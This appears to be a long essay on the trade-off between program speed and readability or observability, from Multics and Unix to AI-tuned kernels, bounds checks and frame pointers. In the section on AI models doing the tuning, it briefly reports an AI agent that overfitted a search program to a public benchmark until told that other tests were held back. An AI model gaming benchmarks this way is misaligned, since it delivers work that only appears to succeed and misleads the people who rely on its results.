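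The team also defined a subset of PL/I that left out features for which the temporary compiler generated terrible code. Reviewers checked that programmers had converted the important modules to the subset. A better compiler replaced the temporary one from late 1969, and practically every converted module ran better. Freiburghouse, who developed the new compiler, wrote in *The Multics PL/1 Compiler* (1969) that it was believed to be the first PL/I compiler to produce fast object programs.

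By 1972 Multics had about 1,500 modules, of which about 250 were in machine language. According to Corbató and colleagues, most of these were tables of data or small routines that carried out a single privileged instruction, which PL/I could not express. The team had rewritten only about half a dozen areas from PL/I into machine language for speed, including the handling of interrupts (signals that make the processor break off its current work) and the code that fetches a missing piece of memory from the drum. Programmers had also rewritten several machine-language programs in PL/I to make them easier to maintain.

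### Unix, a third larger in C

Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson wrote the first versions of Unix at Bell Laboratories in assembler. In the summer of 1973 they rewrote it in C, a high-level language that Ritchie had designed. Their 1974 paper, *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, reports that the new system was about a third larger than the old one. It calls the increase "quite acceptable" because the new system was much easier to understand and modify, and had new features such as letting several users share one copy of a program in memory.

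Unix took up 42K of the 144K bytes of memory on Ritchie and Thompson's machine. If the one-third growth from the rewrite in C applies to that figure, the old system would have needed about 31.5K, and the rewrite took up roughly another 7 per cent of the machine's memory. Ritchie and Thompson described the limits on size as fairly severe throughout, and they counted the system's ability to run on hardware costing as little as $40,000 among its main achievements.

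The figure of a third does not measure the effect of C alone, because the rewrite also added functions. In the retrospective *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, Ritchie (1977) guessed that a well-written C program was typically 20 to 40 per cent larger than careful assembler, and slower by a similar amount or sometimes more. If he was right, C alone could account for the whole third, unless the two men had also tightened the design as they went. Ritchie found it hard to resist redesigning a program while rewriting it, which made the effect of C hard to estimate. He added that a proper study would be somewhat irrelevant, since no result would make his group go back to assembler.

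He had some grounds for confidence. A small fraction of the code used most of the running time, and programmers could use a measuring tool to find which parts to write with particular care. The largest Unix machines served 48 users at once, about twice as many as the manufacturer's own most comparable system. Slower code had evidently not made Unix uncompetitive, although the comparison doesn't show how much C slowed Unix, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

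Neither Multics nor Unix began under much commercial pressure, however. Corbató wrote that his project was not trying to compete with manufacturers, and Ritchie and Thompson were grateful that they had never had to meet anyone else's requirements. IBM, which had customers to satisfy and far more machines to supply, kept using assembler. A research group could weigh its programmers' time against a slower supervisor on one or two machines, while a manufacturer had to weigh a one-time saving in programming against slower performance on every computer it sold.

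### Saving labour and understanding the program

Several changes made compiled code acceptable, and some would have done so even if nobody had ever read the source. The plainest is cheaper hardware, which made the same amount of wasted memory and processor time less expensive. It does not fully explain these decisions, since Ritchie and Thompson accepted a larger system while memory was still tight. Better compilers also reduced the waste, as they did for COBOL between 1960 and 1965. But the Multics team chose PL/I before it had a compiler and kept using it when the compiled code was twice as bad as hand-written code.

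The shortage of programmers gave employers another reason to accept the inefficiency of compiled code, and Computers and Automation devoted a special issue to the problem of computer personnel in August 1965. In Corbató's experience, a programmer finished about the same number of debugged lines a day in assembler as in a high-level language. Each PL/I statement compiled to about ten machine instructions. If half of those were waste, a PL/I statement still did the work of about five hand-written instructions, so a programmer got roughly five times as much done in a day. This saving was only in the labour of programming, and would be just as large for a program that its author wrote, ran and threw away.

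Portability, the ability to move a program to a different make of computer, is less closely connected with legibility. One employee of a Honeywell customer converted 350 COBOL programs for a new machine in nine weeks, or about an hour each. He had little need to follow their logic, because most of the changes were in the section that described the data. Honeywell also sold a system called Liberator, which converted programs for another series of computers directly into programs for Honeywell's own. A firm could therefore move its software without anyone understanding it. Ritchie called the portability of Unix extremely valuable but "originally unplanned", so it cannot have been a reason for the 1973 rewrite.

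Legibility mattered because the programs were so large. The Multics manual for system programmers ran to about 4,000 typed pages, and Corbató said that no single person could keep up with every part of the system. Machine code made this worse because it did not show what its author had intended. On the IBM 7094, for example, an instruction might clear a particular bit as a side effect, and someone reading the code later could not tell whether the program depended on that. In PL/I, programmers could express the goal more directly and leave such details to the compiler.

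Staff turnover made the problem worse. Corbató expected 10 to 20 per cent of a team to leave each year, and each replacement needed at least six to nine months of training. For a team of 50, that comes to at least 2.5 to 7.5 person-years of training every year. Readable source did not remove the need for training, but newcomers could learn from it after its author had left. Corbató also found that even programmers who knew the machine well did not want to work in machine language, because they made too many mistakes.

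Ritchie described the same gain at Bell Laboratories. The assembler version of Unix had been very hard to change, and adding a new device was especially hard. Once Unix was in C, people outside the laboratory could change it too, and more than one university completely rewrote its code for typewriter terminals. The group that had accepted the larger and slower code still got most of the benefit, because its members had to repair and extend the system themselves.

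## Where hand-written assembler survived

Programmers who moved to high-level languages still wrote small amounts of assembler. The Multics team recoded about half a dozen areas for speed, and Hamming let his programmer rewrite an inner loop once the FORTRAN version worked. In 1970, Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made measurements that help explain why so little assembler was usually enough.

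### A few per cent of the source text

Knuth spent three months that summer with about a dozen students and people from the software industry, studying how programmers used FORTRAN. Knuth's *An Empirical Study of FORTRAN Programs* (1971) mainly concluded that programmers need a "profile", a table of how often each statement runs. The group produced profiles with a preprocessor that gave every statement its own counter and added a statement to increase it each time (Leverett 1977, *Performance Evaluation of High-Level Language Systems*). Knuth wanted programs typical of the computer's everyday work. One method he described was to search wastebaskets and recycling bins, though many discarded programs did not compile.

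Counts can be misleading, because a statement that runs 100 times may take longer in total than one that runs 10,000 times if it calls a slow routine. Knuth therefore also used a sampling program, which interrupted the running program at intervals and recorded which instruction that program had reached. One program spent 70 per cent of its time in two system routines that formatted input and output, although the lines that called them accounted for a much smaller share of the counts.

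Bentley (1985), in *Programming Pearls*, quotes Knuth's rule of thumb that, in programs that do not spend most of their time on input and output, a few per cent of the source code accounts for over half the running time. Programmers often repeat a stronger version, that 90 per cent of the time is spent in 10 per cent of the code. Jones (2004), in *Re: 90/10 rule*, suspected this was an urban legend. In Knuth's paper he found one example at 90 per cent, a few at 70 and many at around 50.

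Knuth returned to the subject in a 1974 article on programming style. *Premature optimisation* (2019), a programmer's reading notes on the article, cites his claim that most of the running time is concentrated in about 3 per cent of the source text. This let him be less efficient in the other parts, "which therefore are more readable and more easily written and debugged".

The same article contains the much-quoted line that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". Skarupke (2025) points out in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper* that people use it to dismiss small gains, although Knuth had just defended one of 12 per cent. Knuth thought such a gain worth pursuing in a high-quality program, though not in one he meant to run only once. He wanted programmers to measure which code was critical before optimizing it, because their guesses were usually wrong.

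Knuth's example was a loop that searches a list for an item and adds the item if it is missing. The plain version checks at each step whether it has reached the end of the list and whether it has found the item. Knuth put the item at the end of the list before searching, so the search always succeeds and the loop no longer needs to check for the end. He then made each pass examine two entries instead of one. For a list of 20 entries, he calculated that the first change gained 21 per cent and the second another 12.

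Skarupke tried both changes on a modern processor and gained 13.5 and 7 per cent on very long lists, but nothing on short ones. He found that compilers still don't make such changes. He had to write a little assembler to measure a third version, which counts down instead of up. A reader replied that one of his two compilers had handled that case properly since 2021. But a good hash table, which goes almost directly to the right entry instead of searching, made all these versions unnecessary even for very small sets. The Multics programmers had also gained more from a better design than they could expect from recoding.

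### What a faster hot spot is worth

A hot spot is the small part of a program in which most of the running time is spent. If it takes a share *f* of the time and a programmer makes it *s* times faster, the program as a whole becomes

```
1 / ((1 - f) + f/s)
```

times faster. This formula is known as Amdahl's law. Take a program that runs for 100 seconds, 90 of them in the hot spot. Making the hot spot ten times faster cuts the 90 seconds to 9, so the program takes 19 seconds and is 5.3 times faster. However fast the hot spot becomes, the other 10 seconds remain, so the program can never be more than ten times faster.

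| Share of time in the hot spot | Whole program, if the hot spot is 1.1 times faster | Whole program, if it is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.07 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 5.3 | 10 |

Knuth wrote that speeding up the inner loop by 10 per cent speeds up everything by almost 10 per cent. That is true in the bottom row, but the gain is only half as large in the top row, where Jones would put many of Knuth's own programs.

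The formula also explains why programmers stopped using assembler for most of a program but not all of it. Suppose the 100-second program has 1,000 lines of compiled code, 30 of which are the hot spot, and that assembler runs twice as fast. Recoding those 30 lines saves 45 seconds, and recoding the other 970 saves 5 more. On average, recoding a line in the hot spot saves almost 300 times as much time as recoding a line elsewhere, so a programmer who stops after 30 lines gets nine-tenths of the benefit and keeps 97 per cent of the program readable.

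### Who still pays for assembler

Whether those 45 seconds are worth a programmer's week depends on how often the program runs. Video software runs constantly. A codec, the program that compresses video and decompresses it for viewing, repeats the same few calculations for most pixels, and one minute of 4K video at 60 frames a second contains about 30 billion pixels. Modern processors have vector instructions that handle many values at once. Intel's AVX-512, for example, can work on 64 one-byte values at a time.

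Programmers at FFmpeg, an open-source project whose code handles much of the video on the internet, write vector code by hand. In July 2025 they announced a new AVX-512 routine that ran about 100 times as fast as the same function in plain C. The speedup applies to only one function, in a little-used filter. If a function takes 5 per cent of a program's time, making it 100 times faster makes the program about 5 per cent faster. Much of the speedup comes from processing 64 values at a time, so it would shrink if the C compiler made good use of the same instructions.

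The C version also serves as a check on the assembler. The project's test program runs both versions on the same data and compares the results, so a reader can learn from the C what the assembler is supposed to do. The programmers of dav1d, a decoder for the AV1 video format, work the same way. The Alliance for Open Media, whose members include Google, Netflix and Amazon, helped to fund dav1d. Streaming companies save bandwidth if viewers' devices can decode a newer format, and at 60 frames a second a device has under 17 milliseconds to decode each frame. Volunteers do much of the work on FFmpeg, so its largest users get much of their speed from work they don't pay for.

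Cryptographic code runs whenever a browser opens a secure page. In a 2015 talk, *The death of optimizing compilers*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quoted an explanation from the web company Cloudflare, which was encrypting traffic for over a million sites and used assembler to keep down the load on its Intel servers. Cloudflare paid for the servers, so it kept the saving. In 2024 Amazon reported that new assembler routines had raised the rate at which its Graviton2 processors could produce RSA signatures by 33 to 94 per cent, depending on key length. At the upper figure, about half as many processors could do the same signing work.

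Cryptographers also choose assembler to stop secret keys from leaking through timing. If a program takes slightly longer when a digit of the key is 1, an attacker can time it and work out the key. A programmer can write C that takes the same time for every key, but a compiler may optimize it into code that does not. Assembler lets the programmer fix the steps, but readers still struggle to see what the routine computes. Amazon addressed this by publishing proofs, checked by trusted software, that its routines compute the right results.

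Scientific software and AI models both depend on linear algebra, the arithmetic of large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, nearly all of them in a loop a few lines long. The standard version of this code, from the Netlib collection, is in readable FORTRAN. OpenBLAS, a free library, replaces the innermost loops with assembler written for each type of processor. In his talk, Bernstein challenges people to name a compiler that could make the Netlib code run a standard test as fast as OpenBLAS. The challenge is a taunt, and he gives no timings. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia all pay engineers to tune such libraries, which they would have little reason to do if compilers could produce equally fast code. A faster library makes their chips more attractive, and every program that calls it benefits without changes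 to its own source.

Some of the most expensive hot spots are now in AI companies' code. A kernel is a routine that a graphics processor (GPU) runs on many pieces of data at once. Most programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in an extended form of C++. PTX is a lower-level notation, much like assembler, that Nvidia's software translates into the chip's real instructions. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (December 2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used custom PTX instructions in the code that passes data between GPUs. The company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for this task and tuned the code to interfere less with the units doing the arithmetic.

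DeepSeek did not report separately how much performance it gained from PTX. It did report that training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which cost about $5.6 million at its assumed price of $2 an hour. A 1 per cent saving would have been worth about $56,000, and a 10 per cent saving more than $500,000. For a developer that spends $1 billion on computing, a 1 per cent saving is $10 million, enough to pay a team of engineers for a year. DeepSeek paid for writing the code and kept the savings, so it had good reason to write it.

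### Bernstein's forecast and Regehr's reply

Bernstein argued in the same talk that compilers would matter less and less to speed. He imagined a program that spends 400 milliseconds opening a file, 800 displaying it and 400 cleaning up, so displaying takes half the time. When processors become twice as fast, users open bigger files, until displaying takes 800 milliseconds again. Opening and cleaning up now take 200 each, and displaying takes two-thirds of the total. The next two doublings in speed raise its share to 80 per cent and then 89.

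Bernstein argued that more and more code runs "freezingly cold", so nobody needs to optimise it, while the hot spots take a growing share of the running time. If displaying takes half of a program's time, a compiler that doubles the speed of everything else saves a quarter of the total, but once displaying takes 89 per cent, the same compiler saves less than 6 per cent. In his view, experts write the fastest hot spots by hand, which leaves optimising compilers with the hot spots that no expert has reached yet. He called the code that compilers produce there mediocre.

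Bernstein thought that compilers could not catch up with the experts because their designers had defined the job too narrowly. No compiler, for example, replaces a slow sorting method with a fast one. Knuth had described a related obstacle decades earlier, in a passage reproduced on Bernstein's web page *Writing high-speed software*. He and his students had tried to work out how a compiler could match their best hand-optimised programs. Each time, the compiler needed facts about the data that only the programmer had, such as whether certain cases could ever arise. They could not think of a good language for giving the compiler those facts. FORTRAN's FREQUENCY statement had been one small attempt to do so.

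John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, disagreed in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*. He accepted that plenty of frequently run code deserves hand-tuning, but argued that people who can do it well are scarce and expensive, and that the code they write costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes a program 50 per cent faster, much less of it needs their attention. Compilers also shrink programs, including code that rarely runs, which helps on cheap devices with little memory. A few thousand people work on compiler optimisation, and almost everyone who uses a computer benefits. A modern compiler team can spread its costs over billions of machines, compared with 66 for IBM's FORTRAN compiler.

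Whether hand-written assembler is worthwhile depends mainly on how evenly a program's running time is spread across its functions. Svilen Kanev, whose team analysed running time across Google's computers, replied under Regehr's post that Google's programs had very flat profiles, meaning that their running time was spread over many functions. Another reader took one of the team's graphs to show 400 functions sharing 80 per cent of the time. Each would then take 0.2 per cent on average, which is all an expert would save by making one function infinitely fast. A compiler that made all 400 run 5 per cent faster would save almost 4 per cent.

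A third reader objected that mature programs have flat profiles because engineers have already found and fixed the hot spots. Bernstein had already called this argument obsolete, because data volumes keep growing and people eventually run out of ways to speed up the code. For Google's programs, the evidence favours Regehr, because Kanev described measurements of software in use, whereas Bernstein's file viewer was a hypothetical example. Codecs and ciphers do fit Bernstein's description. Neither Bernstein nor Regehr wanted programmers to write rarely run code in assembler, so on either view most source code stays readable.

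### When an AI model does the tuning

Regehr's argument relied on experts being scarce and expensive. It was a good argument when he made it, but AI models have since made their skill much cheaper. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, had made a kernel used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. By the speed-up formula, that kernel must have taken about 5 per cent of training time. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel, up to 32.5 per cent faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers do not normally touch.

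Dan Luu, an engineer who has worked on processors and on Microsoft's Bing search engine, makes the general case in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*. He used to have to decide whether a 2 per cent gain was worth the days of work needed to verify the change. He now puts the saving in human time at a thousandfold or more in many cases, and in money at perhaps a thousandfold, so many more small gains are worth pursuing.

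The gains Luu measured himself are modest. He had an AI agent work for a month on a program that searches text for patterns, then had it add a component that translates each pattern into machine code while an ordinary search is running. A few very simple searches ran two to four times faster, but the gain was about 7 per cent on a representative set that the agent had not tuned for. In another experiment, which took a few minutes of his time, he had an agent tune the program to his own past searches. The program then ran 2 per cent faster than the standard tool on searches the agent had not seen.

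During the month of tuning, the agent also fitted the program so closely to a public set of speed tests that the program ran more than ten times slower than the best rivals on other tests. It produced a respectable program only after Luu told it that he was holding back other tests. He considers current models poor at designing experiments, and warns that a model told just to optimise will often make bad mistakes that the user has to catch. He wrote up these results quickly and expects them to contain errors. He does not think programmers have quite reached the point of wanting everything in assembler.

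Still, cheap programming labour weakens the economic case for high-level languages. The 1950s computing centre spent 75 per cent of its budget on programming and 25 per cent on running programs. FORTRAN was supposed to cut programming to 15 per cent of the original budget, which would have saved enough for programs to take 3.4 times as long to run. If AI models made programming a hundred times cheaper in both languages, the centre would spend 0.75 per cent of the original budget on programming in assembler or 0.15 per cent in FORTRAN. The saving of 0.6 per cent would cover only a 2.4 per cent increase in running time.

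These numbers are invented, and a hundredfold saving on all of programming is a strong assumption. People still have to catch the mistakes that Luu describes, and the cost of that work may not fall as fast as the cost of writing code. A model may also do better with a high-level program because it is shorter. On Multics, one high-level statement stood for about ten machine instructions. But the direction is clear, because firms accepted slower code largely to save labour, and readable source came with it. If the labour saving shrinks, readability alone has to justify more of the lost speed.

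In *Programming language choice is becoming a build option* (2026), Jones asks what significant problems high-level languages solve once coding agents write the software. He says their original purpose was to make it cheaper to move programs between machines, but IBM built FORTRAN to save labour on one model of computer, and Ritchie had not planned the portability of Unix. His question is still fair, and one of the better answers is that high-level languages help people check programs. Someone who has to approve a program written by a model can check a short FORTRAN program more easily than its much longer equivalent in assembler.

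Knuth suggested in 1974 that a programmer could write a clear program, however slow, and then direct a system that transformed it step by step into a fast one. The system would keep the original and the list of transformations, so that people could still understand and maintain the program years later. AI models make such a system much more practical than it was then, and the FFmpeg programmers already do something similar when they test assembler against C. The readable version adds nothing to the running time. But someone has to pay to keep it consistent with the fast one, and a firm in a hurry could let a model change the fast version directly, as COBOL programmers once patched machine code.

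## Paying to catch errors and see inside programs: bounds checks and frame pointers

Among the slowdowns that programmers have accepted, bounds checks and frame pointers are the closest to a monitorability tax. A bounds check catches a common kind of error while the program runs, and frame pointers help engineers see what a running program is doing. Both slow the program down but save little labour in writing it, whereas firms that moved from assembler to FORTRAN or COBOL lost some speed and got cheaper programming in return.

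### What a bounds check does

An array is a row of memory cells that a program refers to by number. Suppose an array has 20 entries, numbered 0 to 19, and starts at cell 1,000. To fetch entry *i*, the processor adds *i* to 1,000 and reads that cell. If a mistake elsewhere has made *i* equal to 25, the processor reads cell 1,025, which belongs to something else. A program with bounds checks tests the number first:

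```
if i < 0 or i > 19, stop and report an error
otherwise fetch the cell at 1000 + i
```

The test adds a few instructions to each access. Without it, a bad read may produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. A bad write may damage data that the program doesn't use until much later, so the failure appears far from its cause. An attacker who can choose *i* may be able to read secrets, or overwrite the cell that determines which instruction the processor runs next.

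Tony Hoare put this test into a compiler for ALGOL 60 that Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer, first delivered in 1963. He wanted every program, however faulty, to give either a result or an error message that made sense in terms of its source code. The compiled program therefore checked every subscript against both limits each time it was used. Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off in production runs. *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare's Turing Award lecture (1980), reports that they unanimously urged the company not to provide one, because they already knew how often these errors occurred in production, where missing one could be disastrous.

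Those customers had reason to save space, because a program even one word too big for the machine's memory could not run. But Hoare doesn't say how many customers the company asked or how much the checks slowed their programs. The customers had also used the checks for years and seen what errors they caught. They were less keen on a safeguard that made more work for programmers. In 1963 Hoare passed on their request to relax ALGOL's rule that a program must declare every variable. That rule catches misspelt names without slowing the program.

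### Decades of unchecked C

In 1980, Hoare noted with "fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned this lesson. C, the language of Unix, was then spreading without bounds checks. A C function that works on an array usually receives only the address of the first entry, so the compiler can't check *i* against the array's length. The programmer can pass the length separately and write the check by hand, but may forget.

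A compiler could add the checks automatically if it kept a record of the length with every pointer (a stored address). The program would then have to update the pointer and the record together, even when several of its parts were running at once. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute were working on this in about 2014, and the institute's *Compiler-Enforced Buffer Overflow Elimination* describes the overhead of existing approaches as an obstacle to adoption.

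The Heartbleed flaw, which became public in 2014, was a missing bounds check in OpenSSL, a C library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A visitor could send a server a message of a few bytes, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

*Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reviews the memory-safety flaws that attackers exploited between July 2014 and December 2023. About 40 per cent involved access outside the intended bounds, and Google's researchers couldn't classify another 11 per cent.

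Herb Sutter, who chaired the C++ standards committee for many years, thinks that critics exaggerate the danger of C++. He points out that only three of the ten most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2025 list from MITRE, a research organisation, concerned programming language safety. He also blames C for most of those flaws, although his evidence for separating the two languages is a study from 2019. Still, two of the three weaknesses he counts are out-of-bounds reads and writes.

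Newer languages such as Java, Python, Go and Rust check bounds by default. C++ followed C in leaving out the checks, even for its own array type, the vector, although a vector records its length. Companies that sold unchecked software benefited from the speed, while much of the harm from a break-in fell on the people whose data it exposed.

### What the checks cost Google

Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, far too many to rewrite quickly in another language. Instead, it switched on a "hardened" version of the standard C++ library, which checks that the index is within bounds each time a program accesses an element of a vector. Most programs need no changes to their source code. Google turned on the checks in Chrome in 2022 and later across its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube. They slowed its services by an average of 0.30 per cent.

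Compilers are part of the reason that the figure is so low. This loop adds up every entry in a vector called v:

```
for (i = 0; i < v.size(); i++)
    sum = sum + v[i];
```

The loop only continues while *i* is below the vector's length, so the compiler can prove that the check on `v[i]` never fails and leave it out. It has to keep the check if the program reads *i* from a file. Compiler writers developed this kind of analysis to make programs faster, as the FORTRAN team did with its loops, but it also reduces the overhead of safety checks. Google's engineers also found an unnecessary check in the library itself. Removing it cut the average overhead from 0.35 to 0.30 per cent, and they gave the fix to the LLVM project, which maintains the library.

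Even a 0.3 per cent overhead can be expensive, since on a fleet of 100,000 servers it amounts to 300 servers. Google says the change needed substantial computing resources. The change also took more than a year. The engineers first ran the checks in tests, found hundreds of bugs, and then spent several months extending the checks from a few services to the rest.

The bounds checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs in Google's code, some over a decade old, and the company expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Fixing the bugs reduced crashes from invalid memory access by 30 per cent. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff tried to break into its systems. These are Google's own figures, but the company pays for the servers, so it had little reason to underestimate the cost.

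Teams at Google could opt out of the checks, and very few did. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) reports that five services opted out entirely, because of concerns about reliability or speed. Google's slides for a 2025 LLVM meeting put the number of its production services at roughly 100,000. In the remaining code, the security team bypassed the checks in only seven places, where the code was correct but the compiler couldn't verify it.

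Checks of this kind are becoming standard. Dargo (2026), in *C++26: Standard library hardening*, notes that all three major C++ libraries already had hardened modes, but these differed. The new C++ standard defines a common version. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, reports that the committee finished its technical work on the standard in March 2026. He writes that programmers get the protection "just by recompiling", but according to the community site wrocpp, they still have to add a line to their build settings.

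The hardened library can't protect code that uses bare pointers until someone converts it. In an example from Apple's slides for LLVM (2025), a function takes a pointer and a separate count, and the programmer replaces the pointer with a "span", which carries its own length so the library can check each access. Apple has done this across tens of millions of lines. Its engineers converted more than 30,000 lines of modern C++ an hour. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 330 hours. Older C-style code took much more work.

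### How one register shows who called whom

A sampling profiler, like the program Knuth used in 1970, checks at intervals which part of a program is running. Learning that a rounding function takes 40 per cent of the time may not help an engineer much, because hundreds of other functions could be calling it. The engineer also needs to know which function called it, which function called that one, and so on.

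A running program keeps this information in an area of memory called the stack. Each function call adds a block, or frame, that holds the function's own variables and the place to return to when it finishes. If the compiler sets aside one register as a frame pointer, that register always holds the address of the current frame. Each frame stores the address of the one before, so the profiler can follow the chain:

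```
frame pointer -> frame of round
                 frame of total     (called round)
                 frame of report    (called total)
                 frame of main      (called report)
```

The program can run without this chain because the compiler sets the size of each frame. Without the chain, an outside profiler has to work out the sizes from detailed tables in a format called DWARF. Galindo Salgado, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEP 831*, timed both methods on a chain of 64 frames. Following the frame pointers took 116 billionths of a second, about 210 times faster than the average of three programs that used DWARF. At 10,000 samples a second, frame pointers would take up 0.12 per cent of a processor's time, and the slowest of the alternatives would take up 24 per cent. An engineer can leave a profiler running on a busy server if it uses 0.12 per cent of a processor's time, but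 not if it uses 24 per cent.

Frame pointers use up a register, and each function needs about three extra instructions to save, set and restore it. The lost register mattered a good deal on older 32-bit processors, which had about six available for general use. In 2004 Roger Sayle changed GCC, the compiler that most Linux systems use, to omit frame pointers on those machines by default. Gregg (2024), in *The Return of the Frame Pointers*, says Sayle also made the change because he wanted GCC to outperform Intel's compiler and believed that debuggers had other ways to read the stack.

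GCC's developers then made the same change for 64-bit processors, which have 16 such registers and so gained much less. Eric Schrock, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, objected that November that the small gain hardly justified making programs so hard to debug. He was probably right, but the setting stayed for almost twenty years, and profilers on most Linux systems gave broken or incomplete results. At least part of the reason was competition between compilers over speed.

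### Companies that restored them for themselves

Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer, joined Netflix in 2014 and found that its profilers couldn't follow the calls in its Java programs. He modified Java to keep frame pointers and compiled his own copy of the C library that nearly every Linux program uses. The overhead was under 1 per cent in most of Netflix's services, and often too small to measure. Engineers used the profiles to find improvements of between 5 and 500 per cent.

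One unusual service at Netflix ran 10 per cent slower with frame pointers, though Gregg couldn't confirm that they caused all of the slowdown. Its developers first used frame pointers on a single copy kept for profiling. They later switched them on everywhere because they were finding gains that outweighed the slowdown.

If frame pointers slow programs by 1 per cent, a company with 10,000 servers needs 100 more to do the same work. Suppose a profile then shows how to cut the computing by 5 per cent in a program that occupies 2,000 of those servers. That fix frees 100 servers, which offsets the slowdown, and any further fix is a net saving.

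Google and Meta also kept frame pointers in their own software. Most other companies didn't have staff who could rebuild an operating system. The large companies had little to gain by persuading Linux distributors to change their defaults, since they had already solved the problem for themselves. When some of their engineers did try, the mailing-list discussion ran to 116 posts.

### Fedora votes twice

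Fedora is a Linux distribution, an operating system with thousands of programs that its volunteers and sponsors compile and publish together. In June 2022 three engineers at Meta proposed compiling all of it with frame pointers. Developers could already rebuild their own programs with frame pointers, but a single library without them breaks the chain used to trace function calls, so developers would have had to rebuild every library as well.

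In their proposal, the three engineers, De Meyer, Cavalca and Nakryiko, compared versions of Fedora with and without frame pointers. With them, GCC took 2.4 per cent longer to compile the Linux kernel, and the graphics program Blender took 2 per cent longer to draw a test image. The speed of encryption, compression and the Redis database hardly changed. Python slowed the most, by 1 to 10 per cent depending on the test.

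The news site Phoronix ran its own tests and warned of significant slowdowns in *The Performance Cost To A Proposed Fedora 37 CFLAGS/CXXFLAGS Change*. The proposal's supporters repeated Phoronix's Redis test and found a difference of at most 2 per cent. But the bad publicity was still a problem. *Fedora's tempest in a stack frame* (Corbet, 2023) reports that even a supporter of the change feared benchmark sites would "roast" Fedora for slowing down the whole distribution.

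Compiler specialists at Red Hat, Fedora's main sponsor, opposed the change throughout. Other opponents complained that programs would run slower for every user so that a few developers could profile them more easily. One of them wrote on Fedora's mailing list that it was a particularly bad idea to destroy programs' performance to help people improve it. A supporter replied that those few developers' improvements reached everyone else.

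Fedora's steering committee rejected the frame pointer proposal in November 2022, then approved it on 3 January 2023 by six votes to one. In the meantime, supporters had agreed to exempt Python. The committee had also accepted a security feature that slowed programs by an unknown amount, which made its objection to frame pointers look inconsistent. The second vote came at short notice after the holidays, and one critic said the proposal had returned because big corporations disliked the first result. Fedora's leader denied bad faith but agreed that people had not had enough notice.

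The committee had approved the change as a trial and reviewed it that October in mhayden's ticket, *Re-evaluate -fno-omit-frame-pointer compile flag for F40*. By then the supporters had some results. One developer had doubled the speed of the GNOME desktop's terminal library in about two weeks, though he wrote in GNOME's *Frame Pointers in the Media* (2024) that he had not known the code before. Another had used profiles to make the QEMU emulator 6 per cent faster in one kind of work, and estimated that frame pointers slowed it by about 1 per cent.

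An opponent replied that the QEMU gain helped only people emulating a different type of processor, and only because Fedora had left a debugging feature on. He also blamed frame pointers for a 10 per cent slowdown in GCC, until another participant pointed out that Fedora had been compiling GCC without them for nine months. The committee voted seven to one to keep frame pointers. Nobody had measured whether the improvements outweighed the slowdown across all of Fedora, so the vote rested on a few large gains and the lack of any obvious harm.

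Ubuntu, a more widely used distribution, followed in version 24.04. Smith and Seager (2023), in *Performance engineering on Ubuntu leaps forward with frame pointers by default*, put the slowdown at 1 to 2 per cent in most cases. They left out Python, and also 32-bit processors, where it was greater. Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, worked on the change with Polar Signals, which makes a profiler and so stood to gain customers.

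Python's developers came to accept frame pointers once the slowdown had shrunk. An engineer at Meta traced one of the worst results to a very large function in which GCC was using longer instructions than necessary. Galindo Salgado and colleagues later measured an average slowdown of under 2 per cent and proposed frame pointers as the default for Python 3.15, with an option to leave them out. The Python Steering Council accepted the proposal in April 2026, calling it "an obvious decision" in its *PEP 831* announcement.

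### How much a default can carry

The measurements and decisions suggest roughly how much speed developers would give up.

| Program | Slowdown | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google's C++ services, bounds checks | 0.3% on average | On, except in five services |
| Most Netflix services, frame pointers | Usually under 1% | On in many |
| One Netflix service, frame pointers | About 10% | On |
| Most 64-bit programs in Ubuntu, frame pointers | 1–2% | On |
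| GCC in Fedora, frame pointers | 2.4% | Off |
| Python 3.11 in Fedora, frame pointers | 1–10% | Off |
| Python 3.15, frame pointers | Under 2% on average | On |

Developers generally accepted slowdowns of up to about 2 per cent and made exceptions above that. Netflix's team accepted a much larger slowdown, but it was recovering the lost performance in its own program. Most Fedora users will never run a profiler, so they benefit only when somebody else finds and fixes a problem.

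Low overhead alone was not enough to get these features adopted. Schrock had argued in 2004 that 64-bit processors gained little from dropping frame pointers, but nothing changed until large companies had used them for years and could describe what they had found. Google also had direct reasons to check bounds, since it suffered the crashes and paid for the servers. In both cases, the people who wanted to use machine time on these features could point to specific faults they had found that way, as could Hoare's customers.

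A default then extended the slowdown to people who would never have chosen it individually. Defaults matter most for frame pointers, because developers who keep them get little benefit if the libraries their program uses omit them. The slowdown also shows up in the first benchmark, while the improvements come months later and often in someone else's program. If each package had decided separately, most maintainers would have had good reason to wait for the others.

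But a default doesn't oblige anyone to accept slower programs, as a law or contract might. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which Red Hat sells to businesses, still leaves frame pointers off. Red Hat's engineers are working on other ways to trace calls, and Makarov (2024), in *Limitations of frame pointer unwinding*, argues that frame pointers are not a complete solution. The Linux kernel already uses compact tables that let a profiler trace the kernel's calls without reserving a register. Gregg guesses that Fedora and Ubuntu will have similar tables for ordinary programs by 2029, and will then drop frame pointers again.

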